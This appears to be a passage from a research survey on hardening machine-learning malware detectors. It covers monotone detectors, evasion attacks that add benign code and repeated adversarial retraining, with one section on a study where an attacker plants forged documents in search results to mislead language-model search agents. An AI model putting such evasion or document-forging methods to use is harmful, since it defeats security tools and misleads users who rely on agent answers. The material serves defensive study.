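The most thorough test of monotone detection comes from Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*. They treat an Android app as a set of text strings, one for each Drebin feature. An ordinary neural network gives each feature a list of learned numbers and adds up the lists for all the features in the app. Features typical of benign apps can therefore cancel out evidence of malice. Their detector, MalSets, avoids this in four steps:

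1. A general-purpose text encoder turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers. This works even for strings that never appeared in training.
2. A small network converts each list separately into 200 values, called channels.
3. For each channel, the detector keeps only the largest value among all the app's features.
4. The malice score is a weighted sum of the 200 results, with no negative weights.

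If $r(S)$ is the list of largest values for an app with features $S$, adding features $o$ gives

$$r(S \cup o) = \max\big(r(S), r(o)\big) \ge r(S),$$

where the maximum applies to each channel separately. With two channels, malware at $(0.9, 0.2)$ and an added feature at $(0.3, 0.6)$ give $(0.9, 0.6)$. No channel can fall, and without negative weights the score can't fall either. Only the last step needs a constraint, so the small network in step 2 is free to learn whatever it likes about individual features.

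Step 1 addresses a different weakness, which is that most Drebin detectors use a fixed list of about 10,000 features chosen before training. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the training year, so detectors with a fixed list can't use them.

They used 224,965 apps from Google Play, about 10% of them malware. After training on apps from 2021, each detector received labels for 400 new apps a month, mostly those it classified with the least confidence, and trained on them. The test ran for 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024.

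All five attacks add code fragments from benign apps, up to 100 per sample. Herzog and colleagues calculated how these additions would change the features but did not build the altered apps. The table gives average evasion over the test period when altered samples never enter the training data. DeepDrebin is an ordinary neural network that uses the fixed list of features.

| Attack | How it chooses additions | DeepDrebin | MalSets without the constraint | MalSets |
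|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind random | At random, with no knowledge of the features | 49.5% | 46.9% | 0% |
| Informed random | At random among additions that change the features | 76.8% | 54.1% | 0% |
| AdvDroidZero | By a search guided by the detector's scores | 30.2% | 31.7% | 0% |
| EvadeDroid | At random, keeping only those that lower the score | 99.4% | 71.0% | 0% |
| APG (white-box) | By picking the one that lowers the score most | 100% | 96.5% | 0% |

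The zeros follow from the mathematics, so the experiment mainly confirms that the implementation is correct. They also cover only malware that the detector caught before the attack, and MalSets misses some malware even without an attack. The constraint must cover every route by which an addition can lower the score. When Herzog and colleagues removed the negative weights from only the last layer of DeepDrebin, APG still evaded it every time.

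### Monthly retraining with and without altered samples

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measures clean detection. A detector that catches 40% of malware and is right in 40% of its alarms has an F1 of 40%. Herzog and colleagues also ran the monthly retraining with all new malware altered by APG, so altered samples could be labelled and enter the training data. In one version, the attacker stops once the detector classifies the sample as benign. In the other, the attacker continues until the detector is also so confident that it is unlikely to select the sample for labelling.

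| Detector | F1, no attack | F1 (evasion), attacker stops at benign label | F1 (evasion), attacker also avoids labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% (0%) | 38.4% (0%) |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1% | 36.7% (24.5%) | 30.3% (24.5%) |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 43.6% | 32.3% (26.0%) | 34.1% (20.7%) |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 17.4% (55.4%) | 17.7% (49.5%) |
| Drebin (linear) | 30.5% | 0.0% (100%) | 0.0% (100%) |
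| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 23.9% (0%) | 23.9% (0%) |

The monotone detectors have the same F1 in every column, presumably because APG adds code only when that lowers the detector's score, so it left the malware unaltered. If so, retraining with altered samples makes no difference, and a cross-round table would have only one attacker column, the original malware.

Retraining on altered samples helped other detectors a lot. It cut evasion of the unconstrained version of MalSets from 96.5% to 24.5%. Against the attacker who stops at a benign label, the retrained version was about as good as MalSets, as their 1.7-point difference is within the variation between training runs. But when the attacker also avoided labelling, its F1 was 8 points lower than MalSets's. Hardening only works on samples that someone labels, and a monotone detector doesn't depend on this.

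Without an attack, MalSets beat ten of 12 existing detectors, but DRMD was 5 points better and MalSets' own unconstrained version was almost 10 points better, so the abstract's claim of "state-of-the-art performance" is generous for clean detection. MalSets still did far better than earlier monotone designs. Removing all the negative weights from DeepDrebin, for example, cut its F1 from 37.5% to 13.1%.

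Taking the maximum instead of the sum seems to have contributed more to this than the text encoder, although the paper emphasizes the encoder. An appendix includes a monotone model that also takes the maximum per channel but uses a fixed list of 100,000 features instead of a text encoder. Its F1 was 40.5%, slightly above that of MalSets, but its confidence predicted its errors less reliably.

### When the constraint is worth its cost

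A monotone detector has to score a benign app at least as high as any malware whose visible features the app also contains. Herzog and colleagues count this problem in 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with all strings. If only 3% of malware is affected, the constraint doesn't fully explain why MalSets loses a fifth of its F1. A better monotone detector may be possible with the same features.

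Until someone builds one, the choice depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that each month APG alters either all malware or none, and that altered samples never enter the training data. The unconstrained detector scores 48.1% in months without attacks and 2.3% in months with them, while MalSets scores 38.4% in both. MalSets is then better on average if more than about 21% of months are attacked. If altered samples do enter the training data and the attacker avoids labelling, a rougher calculation from the table gives a threshold of about 54%. Against AdvDroidZero, which works without access to the detector's parameters, the unconstrained detector still scored 36.0% without any hardening, so switching to MalSets would gain very little.

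A defender could also run both detectors and raise an alarm if either one does. MalSets would still catch the malware it already catches, whatever the attacker adds, and the unconstrained detector would catch some of the rest. But the combination would produce the false alarms of both, and Herzog and colleagues didn't test it.

### Removed content and features that only seemed fixed

The guarantee fails as soon as the attacker can lower a feature. In the traffic example, if malware cuts its packets from 0.8 to 0.6, its score falls from 0.4 to $-0.2$ and it evades the monotone detector. EvadeML deletes and swaps content in working PDF malware, so this can happen in practice. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and disguise from their tests. They call both feasible when describing their attacker, but later write that removing malicious features without breaking the malware remains an open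 problem.

MalSets could be especially sensitive to the removal of features. Each channel takes its value from a single feature, so an attacker who removes or disguises that feature lowers the channel to the next-highest value. An ordinary network spreads the evidence over many features. Whether this matters depends on how many features in an app indicate the same malicious behaviour.

Deciding which features an attacker can't lower takes judgement, which can be wrong. Incer and colleagues noticed that a program can load the same library function in two ways. If each way had its own feature, an attacker could easily turn one off by switching to the other, so they merged the two features. They also concede that an attacker could probably replace an imported function with another way to get the same result, and they aim only to make evasion harder.

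Digital signatures, which they kept, can also be easier to get than they seem. Adload's makers, for example, quickly replaced their revoked developer certificates. A signature from a company such as Microsoft is harder to get, but a detector that treated both kinds of signature alike would have been easy to fool.

A feature can also change while the malware's behaviour stays the same. Tong and colleagues built an attack that writes certain names in a PDF file in an equivalent form that one detector's feature extraction doesn't recognise. The malicious script still runs, but the conserved features that should reveal it disappear from the feature vector. They report that detectors hardened on simulated attacks remained robust even to this attack. So a defender who has chosen features carefully may still benefit from hardening, because it can protect against mistakes in that choice.

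## Whether later rounds are stronger than earlier ones

If hardening exhausts the attacker's options, each detector should be better than the one before it, but this needn't be true if hardening goes in cycles. The difference affects which round each side should choose. If the newest detector misses less malware in every batch than the older ones do, the defender should run only that one. If each detector does well on some batches and badly on others, the defender has no special reason to prefer the newest and may need to choose at random.

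Strength is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. It is cyclic if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A contest can be partly transitive and partly cyclic.

### Two invented tables

Both tables give miss rates and leave out the original malware, so the direct attacks are on the diagonal.

| Transitive | Samples 1 | Samples 2 | Samples 3 | Average |
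|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 0 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Detector 1 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Detector 2 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 40% | 50% | 40% |

| Cyclic | Samples 1 | Samples 2 | Samples 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 0 | 70% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Detector 1 | 10% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Detector 2 | 40% | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

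In the transitive table, each new detector misses on average 10 percentage points less malware than the one before it, and each new batch of malware gets on average 10 points more past the detectors. In the cyclic table, every average is 40%, so no round is stronger on average than another.

The next step is to check for reversals, where one batch of samples does better than another against one detector but worse against a different one. In the cyclic table, detector 1 misses 70% of samples 2 and 10% of samples 1, while detector 2 misses 10% of samples 2 and 40% of samples 1. The transitive table has no reversals. Samples 3 do best against every detector and detector 2 does best against every batch, so both sides should use their newest, and the miss rate is 40%. In the cyclic table, any detector used alone can miss 70%, but picking one of the three at random, with equal probability, keeps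 the average miss rate to 40%.

The averages alone can mislead because they depend on which opponents are in the table. If the attacker in the cyclic table makes another batch that behaves exactly like samples 3, the averages for detectors 0, 1 and 2 become 32.5%, 40% and 47.5%, so the unhardened detector now looks best. But the attacker has gained no new option, and the defender's best mixture still guarantees 40%.

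Direct attacks alone are even less informative, because their miss rate stays flat in both tables, at 40% in the transitive one and 70% in the cyclic one. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Many hardening experiments report only direct attacks. In Wu and colleagues' four rounds, for example, evasion fell steadily, but those figures don't show whether the last generator was stronger than the first.

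### Separating the two kinds of strength

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, define the two patterns exactly for games in which both players choose from the same set of strategies. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be positive when $v$ beats $w$ and negative when it loses. The game is transitive if each strategy has a rating $f$ such that

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w),$$

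and cyclic if every strategy's wins and losses cancel out over all opponents:

$$\int \phi(v,w)\,dw = 0 \quad \text{for every } v.$$

They prove that every such game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game.

Detectors and samples aren't interchangeable, so the theorem doesn't apply to a cross-round table directly, but a similar split does. Let $m_{ij}$ be the miss rate of detector $i$ on batch $j$, $r_i$ and $c_j$ the row and column averages, and $m$ the overall average. Then

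$$m_{ij} = (r_i + c_j - m) + e_{ij}.$$

The bracket is the miss rate predicted from general strength, and $e_{ij}$ is the part that depends on the particular pairing. For detector 2 and samples 3, the transitive table gives a bracket of $30 + 50 - 40 = 40$, which equals the miss rate. The cyclic table also gives a bracket of $40 + 40 - 40 = 40$, but this leaves 30 points of the miss rate unexplained.

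A leftover doesn't always mean circular strength, because percentages have less room to move near 0 and 100. Chess's Elo ratings avoid this by using log-odds. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 90% against a weak detector equals a rise from 5% to 32% against a strong one, although the gains are 40 and 27 percentage points. Reversals are better evidence of circular strength, because no order-preserving change of scale can remove them.

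Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that a player who looks inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Without detector 0 in the cyclic table, for example, samples 3 do better than samples 1 against both remaining detectors. The attacker might then discard samples 1, although they succeed seven times as often as samples 3 against detector 0.

Self-play trains each new player against the latest one, on the assumption that a player who beats the latest will also beat all the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on two games about dividing limited resources, where strength is highly cyclic. Training against a mixture of all earlier players worked far better than self-play. Weighting those players equally worked about as well as using equilibrium weights from an extended double oracle method, which mildly supports "keep all".

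### Tests against past opponents

Researchers in competitive coevolution, which evolves two competing populations of programs, ran into this problem in the 1990s. Cliff and Miller (1995) evolved simulated pursuers and evaders. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) describes Cliff and Miller's test, which matched the best individual of each generation against the best opponent of every earlier generation. The results were displayed as a shaded grid. Steady progress should produce a smooth gradient, because the older an opponent is, the easier it is to beat. If the populations cycle regularly, the grid should show diagonal bands, because an old strategy keeps becoming effective again.

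Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 such plots in the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular pattern they call tartan. None had regular bands. Based on experiments with programs that play rock-paper-scissors, Cartlidge and Bullock argue that random drift can look the same as tartan, which some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling. Reversals in a table therefore don't prove that a cycle exists. Proving it requires following the best responses back to where they started or examining what the strategies do. The cause of the reversals matters less to a defender who only wants to know whether the newest detector is safe.

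Cliff and Miller's test covers only half of the table, because no individual faces an opponent from a later generation. Nolfi and Floreano filled in the other half in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998). They evolved controllers for small wheeled robots in simulation. The predator had a camera, and the prey had twice the predator's top speed. Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations, and Nolfi and Floreano repeated the simulation ten times. Their "Master Tournament" matched the best individual of each generation against the best opponent from every generation.

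In a real arms race, predators should catch prey from earlier generations and lose to prey from later ones. Even in the best run, predators did about as well against later prey as against earlier prey. Averaged over the ten runs, neither side improved. The predators repeatedly lost and rediscovered the same two classes of strategy.

These robots did face past opponents, since selection tested each one against the best opponents of the ten previous generations. In *Companion slides for the book Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Floreano and Mattiussi report that real robots improved only in the first 20 generations, after which their performance stayed flat or fell. Simione and Nolfi (2019) write that endless cycling had been the most common outcome of such experiments. A short series might therefore show only the early progress and not the cycling. It's hard to say whether this applies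 to five rounds of malware hardening, because a round can change a detector much more than a generation changes a robot.

### Keeping a hall of fame

Rosin and Belew (1997) proposed storing the best individual of each generation in a "hall of fame" and drawing training opponents from it at random. "Keep all" is similar, but trains the detector on the whole archive.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against past ones, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. Training against a hall of fame of past opponents targets historical progress, and can be expected to produce global progress only if what the individuals learn generalises. Nolfi and Pagliuca measure global progress using opponents from independent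 runs. A cross-round table from one series provides only limited evidence of it, from each detector's results on batches made after that detector.

Nolfi and Floreano found that a hall of fame reduced cycling but didn't always produce better robots, and in one of their experiments ordinary coevolution tended to do better. They suggest that a simple strategy that is easy to change can sometimes be more useful than a complex one that works against many opponents. A malware defender who can retrain very quickly might benefit from such a simple strategy, but one who updates slowly has more need of a detector that also works on batches it hasn't seen.

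Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four methods in a predator and prey task. Three used an archive of opponents: the plain hall of fame, a version that removed weaker opponents from the archive, and a version that filled the archive from ten separate populations. The fourth, the Generalist method, had no archive. It trained each candidate against ten opponents, but the candidate replaced an existing individual only if it did better than that individual against the whole opposing population of 80. All four methods led to global progress in the long run, and the Generalist method did best. A defender could copy its main idea by keeping some batches out of training and releasing a new detector only if it also does better than the old one on those batches.

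### Programs evolved against their predecessors

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of the effect of remembering past opponents. It uses Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. In each round, a language model proposes new programs and changes to existing ones, and a search selects those that do best against the champions of the last $K$ rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran this process 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written program.

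A cycle occurs when champion A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Increasing $K$, the number of recent champions that each new program trains against, from 1 to 10 reduced the number of cycles by 77%. The champions were also tested against 317 human-written programs that they had not trained on. The share that a champion beat or tied with rose over the rounds at every value of $K$, including $K = 1$. So programs that trained only against the latest champion formed more cycles but still became stronger on average, which Balduzzi and colleagues' theorem allows.

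Training against a single fixed opponent produced specialist programs. Each beat or tied with only 27.9% of the human programs on average, although together the specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of them. Novo and Morla's "keep latest" detectors are specialists in the same sense.

The 77% figure doesn't carry over directly to malware, because detectors never face other detectors, whereas Core War programs all compete with one another. The smallest possible cycle between detectors and samples therefore involves two of each, while a cycle in Core War needs only three programs. The programs' behaviour also became more similar across runs, which suggests a common general strategy, but the change was so slow that Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs.

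### A table for attacks on search agents

*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a table with separate attackers and defenders. The defenders are search agents, language models that look up documents to answer questions. The attacker inserts a forged document into the search results and evolves a pool of up to ten written strategies for forging such documents. The defender adds descriptions of known strategies to the agent's instructions, without retraining the model.

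Wang and colleagues tested every attacker against every defender on 100 questions, using the model Qwen3-Max. The table gives accuracy, the share of questions the agent answered correctly without any influence from the forgery. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Without an attack, accuracy was 92%.

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 22% | 19% | 21% | 20.7% |
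| Defender 2 | 20% | 21% | 18% | 19.7% |
| Defender 3 | 28% | 22% | 23% | 24.3% |
| Average | 23.3% | 20.7% | 20.7% | 21.6% |

Wang and colleagues point out that attacker 3 is stronger than attacker 1 against all three defenders, which is consistent with steady progress. But attackers 2 and 3 have the same average, with attacker 2 stronger against defenders 1 and 3 and attacker 3 stronger against defender 2. Defender 3 does best against every attacker, so the defender should use the newest version. The attacker's best response is then attacker 2, which does better than the newest attacker by only one question.

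All of this could be noise. Attacker 3 leads attacker 1 by only 1, 2 and 5 points, and at an accuracy of about 20% on 100 questions, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 4 points. Two of the pairings also seem to occur in the main experiment, where the result is 16% instead of 19% for attacker 2 against defender 1, and 22% instead of 18% for attacker 3 against defender 2.

In another test, Wang and colleagues kept the defence fixed while the attacker evolved. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points between rounds 1 and 3 in all six combinations of two models and three question sets. This is better evidence that the attacker was learning something, but it doesn't show whether the attacker's strength was transitive or cyclic, because a rock-paper-scissors player who always faces rock can also improve steadily by playing paper more often. When Wang and colleagues removed the defence,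 the attackers from round 3 were no stronger than those from round 2.

The defence also made little difference to this model, which attacker 1 held to 20% with no defence and 22% against defender 1. With so little pressure to change, the attacker could have kept using much the same strategies, and a cycle would have been unlikely.

### Memory, variety and room for change

Memory has the best support among the conditions that might decide between progress and cycling. Kumar and colleagues varied it directly, and Novo and Morla's tables have large reversals under "keep latest" but only tiny ones among the late "keep all" detectors. A limited memory may not be enough, as the robots with ten generations of past opponents showed. It probably has to cover a whole cycle, which took about 40 generations in Cartlidge and Bullock's simplest rock-paper-scissors experiment.

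Only the defender has a memory in the malware loops described earlier, so those loops don't show whether both sides would make steady progress if the attacker had one too.

Variety seems to help players become stronger. When Kumar and colleagues removed the part of their search that preserves different kinds of programs, performance dropped, especially in later rounds. Balduzzi and colleagues' most successful method encourages players to specialise in beating different opponents. Both results measure strength, so neither shows that variety reduces cycling.

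Players can only make progress if there is something better to find. In rock-paper-scissors, nothing beats choosing the three moves equally often, so players who stop doing that can only keep countering each other. Nolfi and Floreano found that a richer environment made cycling less likely for their robots. A malware detector may likewise need reliable features to fall back on, as in the earlier two-feature example. But if more features can change, the attacker may also find more ways to evade detection.

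For malware, there is too little evidence on variety and room for change to predict which pattern a given contest will follow. Novo and Morla varied only the defender's memory over several rounds. A better experiment would also vary the attack methods and the changeable features, one at a time, and run several independent series under each condition.

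## Whether hardening carries over to other attacks and newer malware

Most of the hardening loops so far used the same attack to generate training samples and to test the hardened detector. Jurečková and colleagues, for example, used only MAB-malware. Hardening often failed when Novo and Morla switched to attacks that changed other features. A real attacker has no reason to use the defender's attack program, and next year's malware will differ from the malware in the training set, so hardening is useful in practice only if it carries over to other attacks and newer malware.

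### Early tests on apps and raw files

*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* compared hardening on altered feature vectors with hardening on altered Android apps. The detectors trained on altered versions of only 40 malicious apps and were tested on 100 others. The results differed most for MaMaDroid, a detector whose features describe how the parts of an app call one another. An attack that rearranges those parts got every test app past the original detector. MaMaDroid still missed all of them after hardening on altered vectors, but missed only 4% after hardening on rearranged apps. The vector attacks change one value at a time, whereas rearranging an app lowers some values and raises others, so the altered vectors had little in common with the rearranged apps.

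The gap was smaller for Drebin. When an attack concealed permission requests, Drebin missed 58% of the malware before hardening, 12% after hardening on altered apps, and 45% to 47% after hardening on altered vectors. Hardening a neural network version of Drebin on one of the vector attacks raised its miss rate from 39% to 50%.

Hardening on one attack that alters real apps often helped against others. A Drebin detector hardened on a randomised version of the permission attack caught 11 to 45 percentage points more of the altered apps from each of the four attacks in the study. But hardening on an attack that encrypts text in the code didn't help against that randomised attack, and it raised the neural network's miss rate by 5 points. The paper suggests that randomised attacks are better for training because each round produces somewhat different samples. With 100 test apps, the smaller differences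 could be due to chance.

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, ran similar tests on MalConv, a Windows detector that reads a file's raw bytes. At best, training on an attack cut the miss rate against it from 26% to 6% when the attack replaced instructions with equivalent ones, from 90% to 5% when it moved instructions elsewhere in the file, and from 84% to 30% when it added bytes at the end. Hardening also reduced the success of attacks the detector hadn't trained on, by up to 65%. A detector trained on all three attacks did almost as well against each as the best detector trained on a single attack.

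Training on random changes of the same kind helped little. Moving instructions at random reduced misses only from 90% to 78%, while training on changes the attack chose to fool the detector reduced them to 13%. Training samples therefore need to expose the detector's weaknesses as well as be varied.

Weak attacks were good enough for training, though. Hardening on attacks that made one pass through the file cut the success rate of the full attack, which could make 200 passes, from 90% to 30%. Hardening on ten-pass attacks cut it to 9%. Training on files enlarged by 1% protected about as well against files enlarged by 3% or 5% as training on the larger files did. For the attack that adds bytes, also training on the larger files reduced the detection rate on unaltered malware from 96% to 17%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

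Lucas and colleagues also trained on files in which they had overwritten the most influential bytes, whether or not the program would still run. This gave some protection against all three attacks, so samples that couldn't work in practice can sometimes help with hardening. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024), a follow-up on speeding up hardening, describes the method as fast and promising but far less effective.

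### Two attacks on seven detectors

McFadden and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this question. Their attack, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Like the attacks on MalSets, it only adds code fragments from benign apps. REPLICANT learns a policy, a general rule for choosing the next fragment based on the app's current features, and applies it to malware that was not in its training data. Most earlier attacks on Android detectors, by contrast, start a new search for every sample.

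In the black-box version, the attacker trains the policy on a stand-in detector and may then query the target detector up to 20 times per sample. On average, 78.8% of the malware evaded detection across 1,764 combinations of stand-in and target. The average was 65.2% for APG, a greedy attack that always adds the fragment that seems to lower the score most, and 59.4% when fragments were chosen at random.

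McFadden and colleagues also sent the target finished samples that had fooled the stand-in, without adapting them further, and only 43.3% got through. Even when the two detectors were of the same kind, used the same features and had trained on different halves of one year's data, finished samples worked 59.4% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the policy. Cross-round tables measure only how finished samples do, so they may greatly understate how well an attacker could do by keeping an old policy and querying the current detector.

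For hardening, they used white-box versions of REPLICANT and APG with the Drebin features and 3,143 code fragments. Each of the 15 rounds went as follows:

1. Train a new REPLICANT policy against the current detector, rewarding it for every drop in the detector's confidence that the app is malicious.
2. Collect every distinct sample that evades the detector at any point in this training, including the early attempts.
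3. Add these samples to the detector's training set and retrain it.

For comparison, they hardened a second set of detectors with APG, which has no training phase, and collected the samples that evaded the detector during APG's searches. They then attacked both sets with REPLICANT and APG, using malware from the two years after the detectors' training data. The table gives the miss rates, averaged over ten repetitions and two training years, with REPLICANT labeled "learned" and APG labeled "greedy".

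| Detector | Learned hardening, learned attack | Learned hardening, greedy attack | Greedy hardening, learned attack | Greedy hardening, greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM (linear, capped weights) | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
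| RAMDA (neural network) | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC (neural network) | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Testing a hardened detector only against the attack used to train it can be misleading. After greedy hardening, the random forest, RAMDA and DRMD missed 8% to 20% of greedy samples but 77% to 87% of samples from the learned attack. Greedy hardening did not protect the linear Drebin detector even from the greedy attack, and it still missed every greedy sample after 15 rounds.

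Learned hardening did far better on average, but not for every detector. It left HCC with a miss rate of 51.2% under the greedy attack, so the paper's claim that it reduces attackers' success to below 17% holds only for the averages. Greedy hardening protected DeepDrebin and HCC against greedy attacks about as well as learned hardening did. The greedy attack also beat the learned one on six of the seven detectors with learned hardening, so REPLICANT's miss rate on those detectors understates what an attacker can do. An attacker who picks the better of the two methods for each detector gets an average of 16.6% of samples past the detectors with learned hardening and 65.7% past the others.

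### Variety, search effort and clean detection

McFadden and colleagues attribute the advantage of learned hardening to the variety of its samples. APG always makes the same choices in the same situation, so each round concentrates on a small set of fragments, and the detector learns to resist only those. REPLICANT's samples come from a policy that is still exploring, so the detector trains on many disguises for each piece of malware.

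This is plausible, and it agrees with what *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* found for randomised attacks. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of variety, because the two attacks also differ in strength and may have contributed different numbers of samples. A cleaner test would draw equally large training sets from both attacks, or train only on REPLICANT samples from the end of each training run.

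How hard the defender searches for new attacks also matters. In a side experiment, McFadden and colleagues gave REPLICANT the same amount of training in every round, and the number of new samples fell from 15,776 in round 1 to 1,930 in round 5 and 134 in round 10. When they instead doubled the training every five rounds, REPLICANT produced 541 new samples in round 10 and 3,444 in round 11, when training doubled again. A loop that stops when an attack of fixed effort finds nothing new, as Jurečková and colleagues' did, may therefore stop too early.

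Hardening also lowered the mean F1 on unaltered apps. In the first month after training, it was 80.4% without hardening, 77.3% with greedy hardening and 74.8% with learned hardening. Most of the loss from learned hardening came from three detectors. SecSVM dropped by 18 points, DRMD by 11 and the linear Drebin detector by 8. The other four stayed within 1.5 points of their original scores.

Over three years without retraining, the order reversed. Average F1 was 26.7% without hardening, 27.8% with greedy hardening and 29.5% with learned hardening. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the altered samples act as new malware variants and help the detectors to recognise later malware. F1 alone can't distinguish this from the possibility that hardened detectors simply label more apps as malicious. That would lower their precision at first but help them later, when the original detectors miss most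 malware.

### An attacker who finds new code fragments

In the tests above, the attacker and defender had the same code fragments. McFadden and colleagues then hardened the detectors with only half of the fragments. The attacker started with the same half, then gained more in steps of a tenth of the full set.

| Mean miss rate under the learned attack | Attacker has the defender's half | Attacker has the full set |
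|---|---|---|
| Learned hardening | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| Greedy hardening | 49.5% | 96.1% |

Learned hardening remained better at every step, but its lead shrank from about 41 points to 5. When the defender had hardened with the full set, the same kind of attacker got only 9.9% of samples through. Almost all of the protection therefore depended on the defender having the attacker's fragments during hardening.

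The new fragments also came from benign apps, so they weren't even a new kind of attack. The result fits the theory of manipulable features fairly well. Hardening makes a detector stop relying on a feature only if the training attack changes that feature, so the detector still relies on other signs of a benign app.

A defender can collect more fragments, but so can the attacker, who needs only a supply of benign apps. McFadden and colleagues conclude that hardening has to continue as long as the attacker's options keep growing. A monotone detector would not need this repeated hardening if the attacker can only add content.

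Doubling the attacker's options is a severe test, and a real attacker may gain new options slowly enough for the defender to keep up. How quickly attackers find new ways to alter malware therefore matters as much as the result, but the experiment doesn't address it.

### Monthly retraining and the loss of robustness

Detectors become outdated even when no one attacks them. McFadden and colleagues report that detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 63.8% of unaltered malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. The malware they still caught also became easier to disguise. The black-box version of REPLICANT got 70.0% of malware from the training year past unhardened detectors, and 95.4% of malware from three years later. Randomly chosen fragments got 46.2% and 87.6% past them.

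The usual remedy is monthly retraining, as in the MalSets tests. McFadden and colleagues also retrained with 400 new labels a month, for three years, and compared retraining with hardening and with two combinations of them. In what they call robust active learning, the defender also runs one round of learned hardening each month on the newly collected malware and adds the resulting samples to the retraining data. The table gives average F1 on unaltered apps and average miss rates under two REPLICANT attackers.

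| Maintenance | F1 | Misses, white-box | Misses, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening at the start | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening at the start, then monthly retraining | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary retraining almost doubled F1 but did very little against the attack. An attack policy from the training period still got 98.2% of samples past detectors updated every month. An attacker with such a policy hardly needs to respond to a defender who retrains only to keep up with new malware.

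Retraining a hardened detector also undid part of the hardening, raising the white-box miss rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. The image experiments showed similar forgetting, but after training on a new attack rather than on ordinary software. Adding a hardening round each month prevented most of the loss and lowered F1 by less than one point.

The miss rates below 1% were measured only against attackers that kept the same policies from the training period for all three years, without retraining. When McFadden and colleagues trained new policies directly against hardened detectors in the earlier test, the mean miss rate was 9.9%, not 0.1%. The two tests differ in other ways, such as the length of the test period, but the attacker's chance to respond probably explains most of the gap. Robust active learning evidently keeps old attacks blocked, but it has not been tested against an attacker who also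 retrains every month.

### A detector built to follow new malware

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tried to harden AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that already adapts to drift. AdvDA turns each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network from image recognition. Every month it trains on a fixed set of older samples and 500 newly labelled ones. A second network learns to distinguish the old samples from the new, while AdvDA learns to represent programs in a way that makes this difficult, so that what it learns from old malware also applies to new malware.

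The researchers used two attacks, a pixel attack and MalGuise. The pixel attack is the projected gradient descent method described earlier. It has full access to the detector and changes every pixel by up to 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 255, even if no program could produce the resulting image. MalGuise has access only to the detector's scores. It changes the program's structure while preserving what the program does, and makes the file at most 5% larger.

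The experiment covered five months of 2024. Each month, Li, Akil and Bertino adapted and hardened the detector with that month's samples and tested it on malware from the next month. Between 35% and 50% of the malware families in each test month hadn't appeared in the month before. The table gives averages over the five months and three false alarm settings (0.5%, 1% and 2%). The table's pixel-hardened detectors were trained on altered versions of both the old and the new samples.

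| Hardened on | Misses, large pixel changes | Misses, MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Small pixel changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Large pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Hardening on small pixel changes cut misses under the small pixel attack from 100% to 3.2%, but it offered little protection when the changes were four times as large. Hardening on the large changes worked better against them but lowered clean detection more. In the raw-byte experiments, by contrast, training on small increases in file size also protected against bigger ones. A bigger increase in file size isn't necessarily a stronger alteration in the way a bigger pixel change is, so there may be no general rule about whether training on weak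 attacks is enough.

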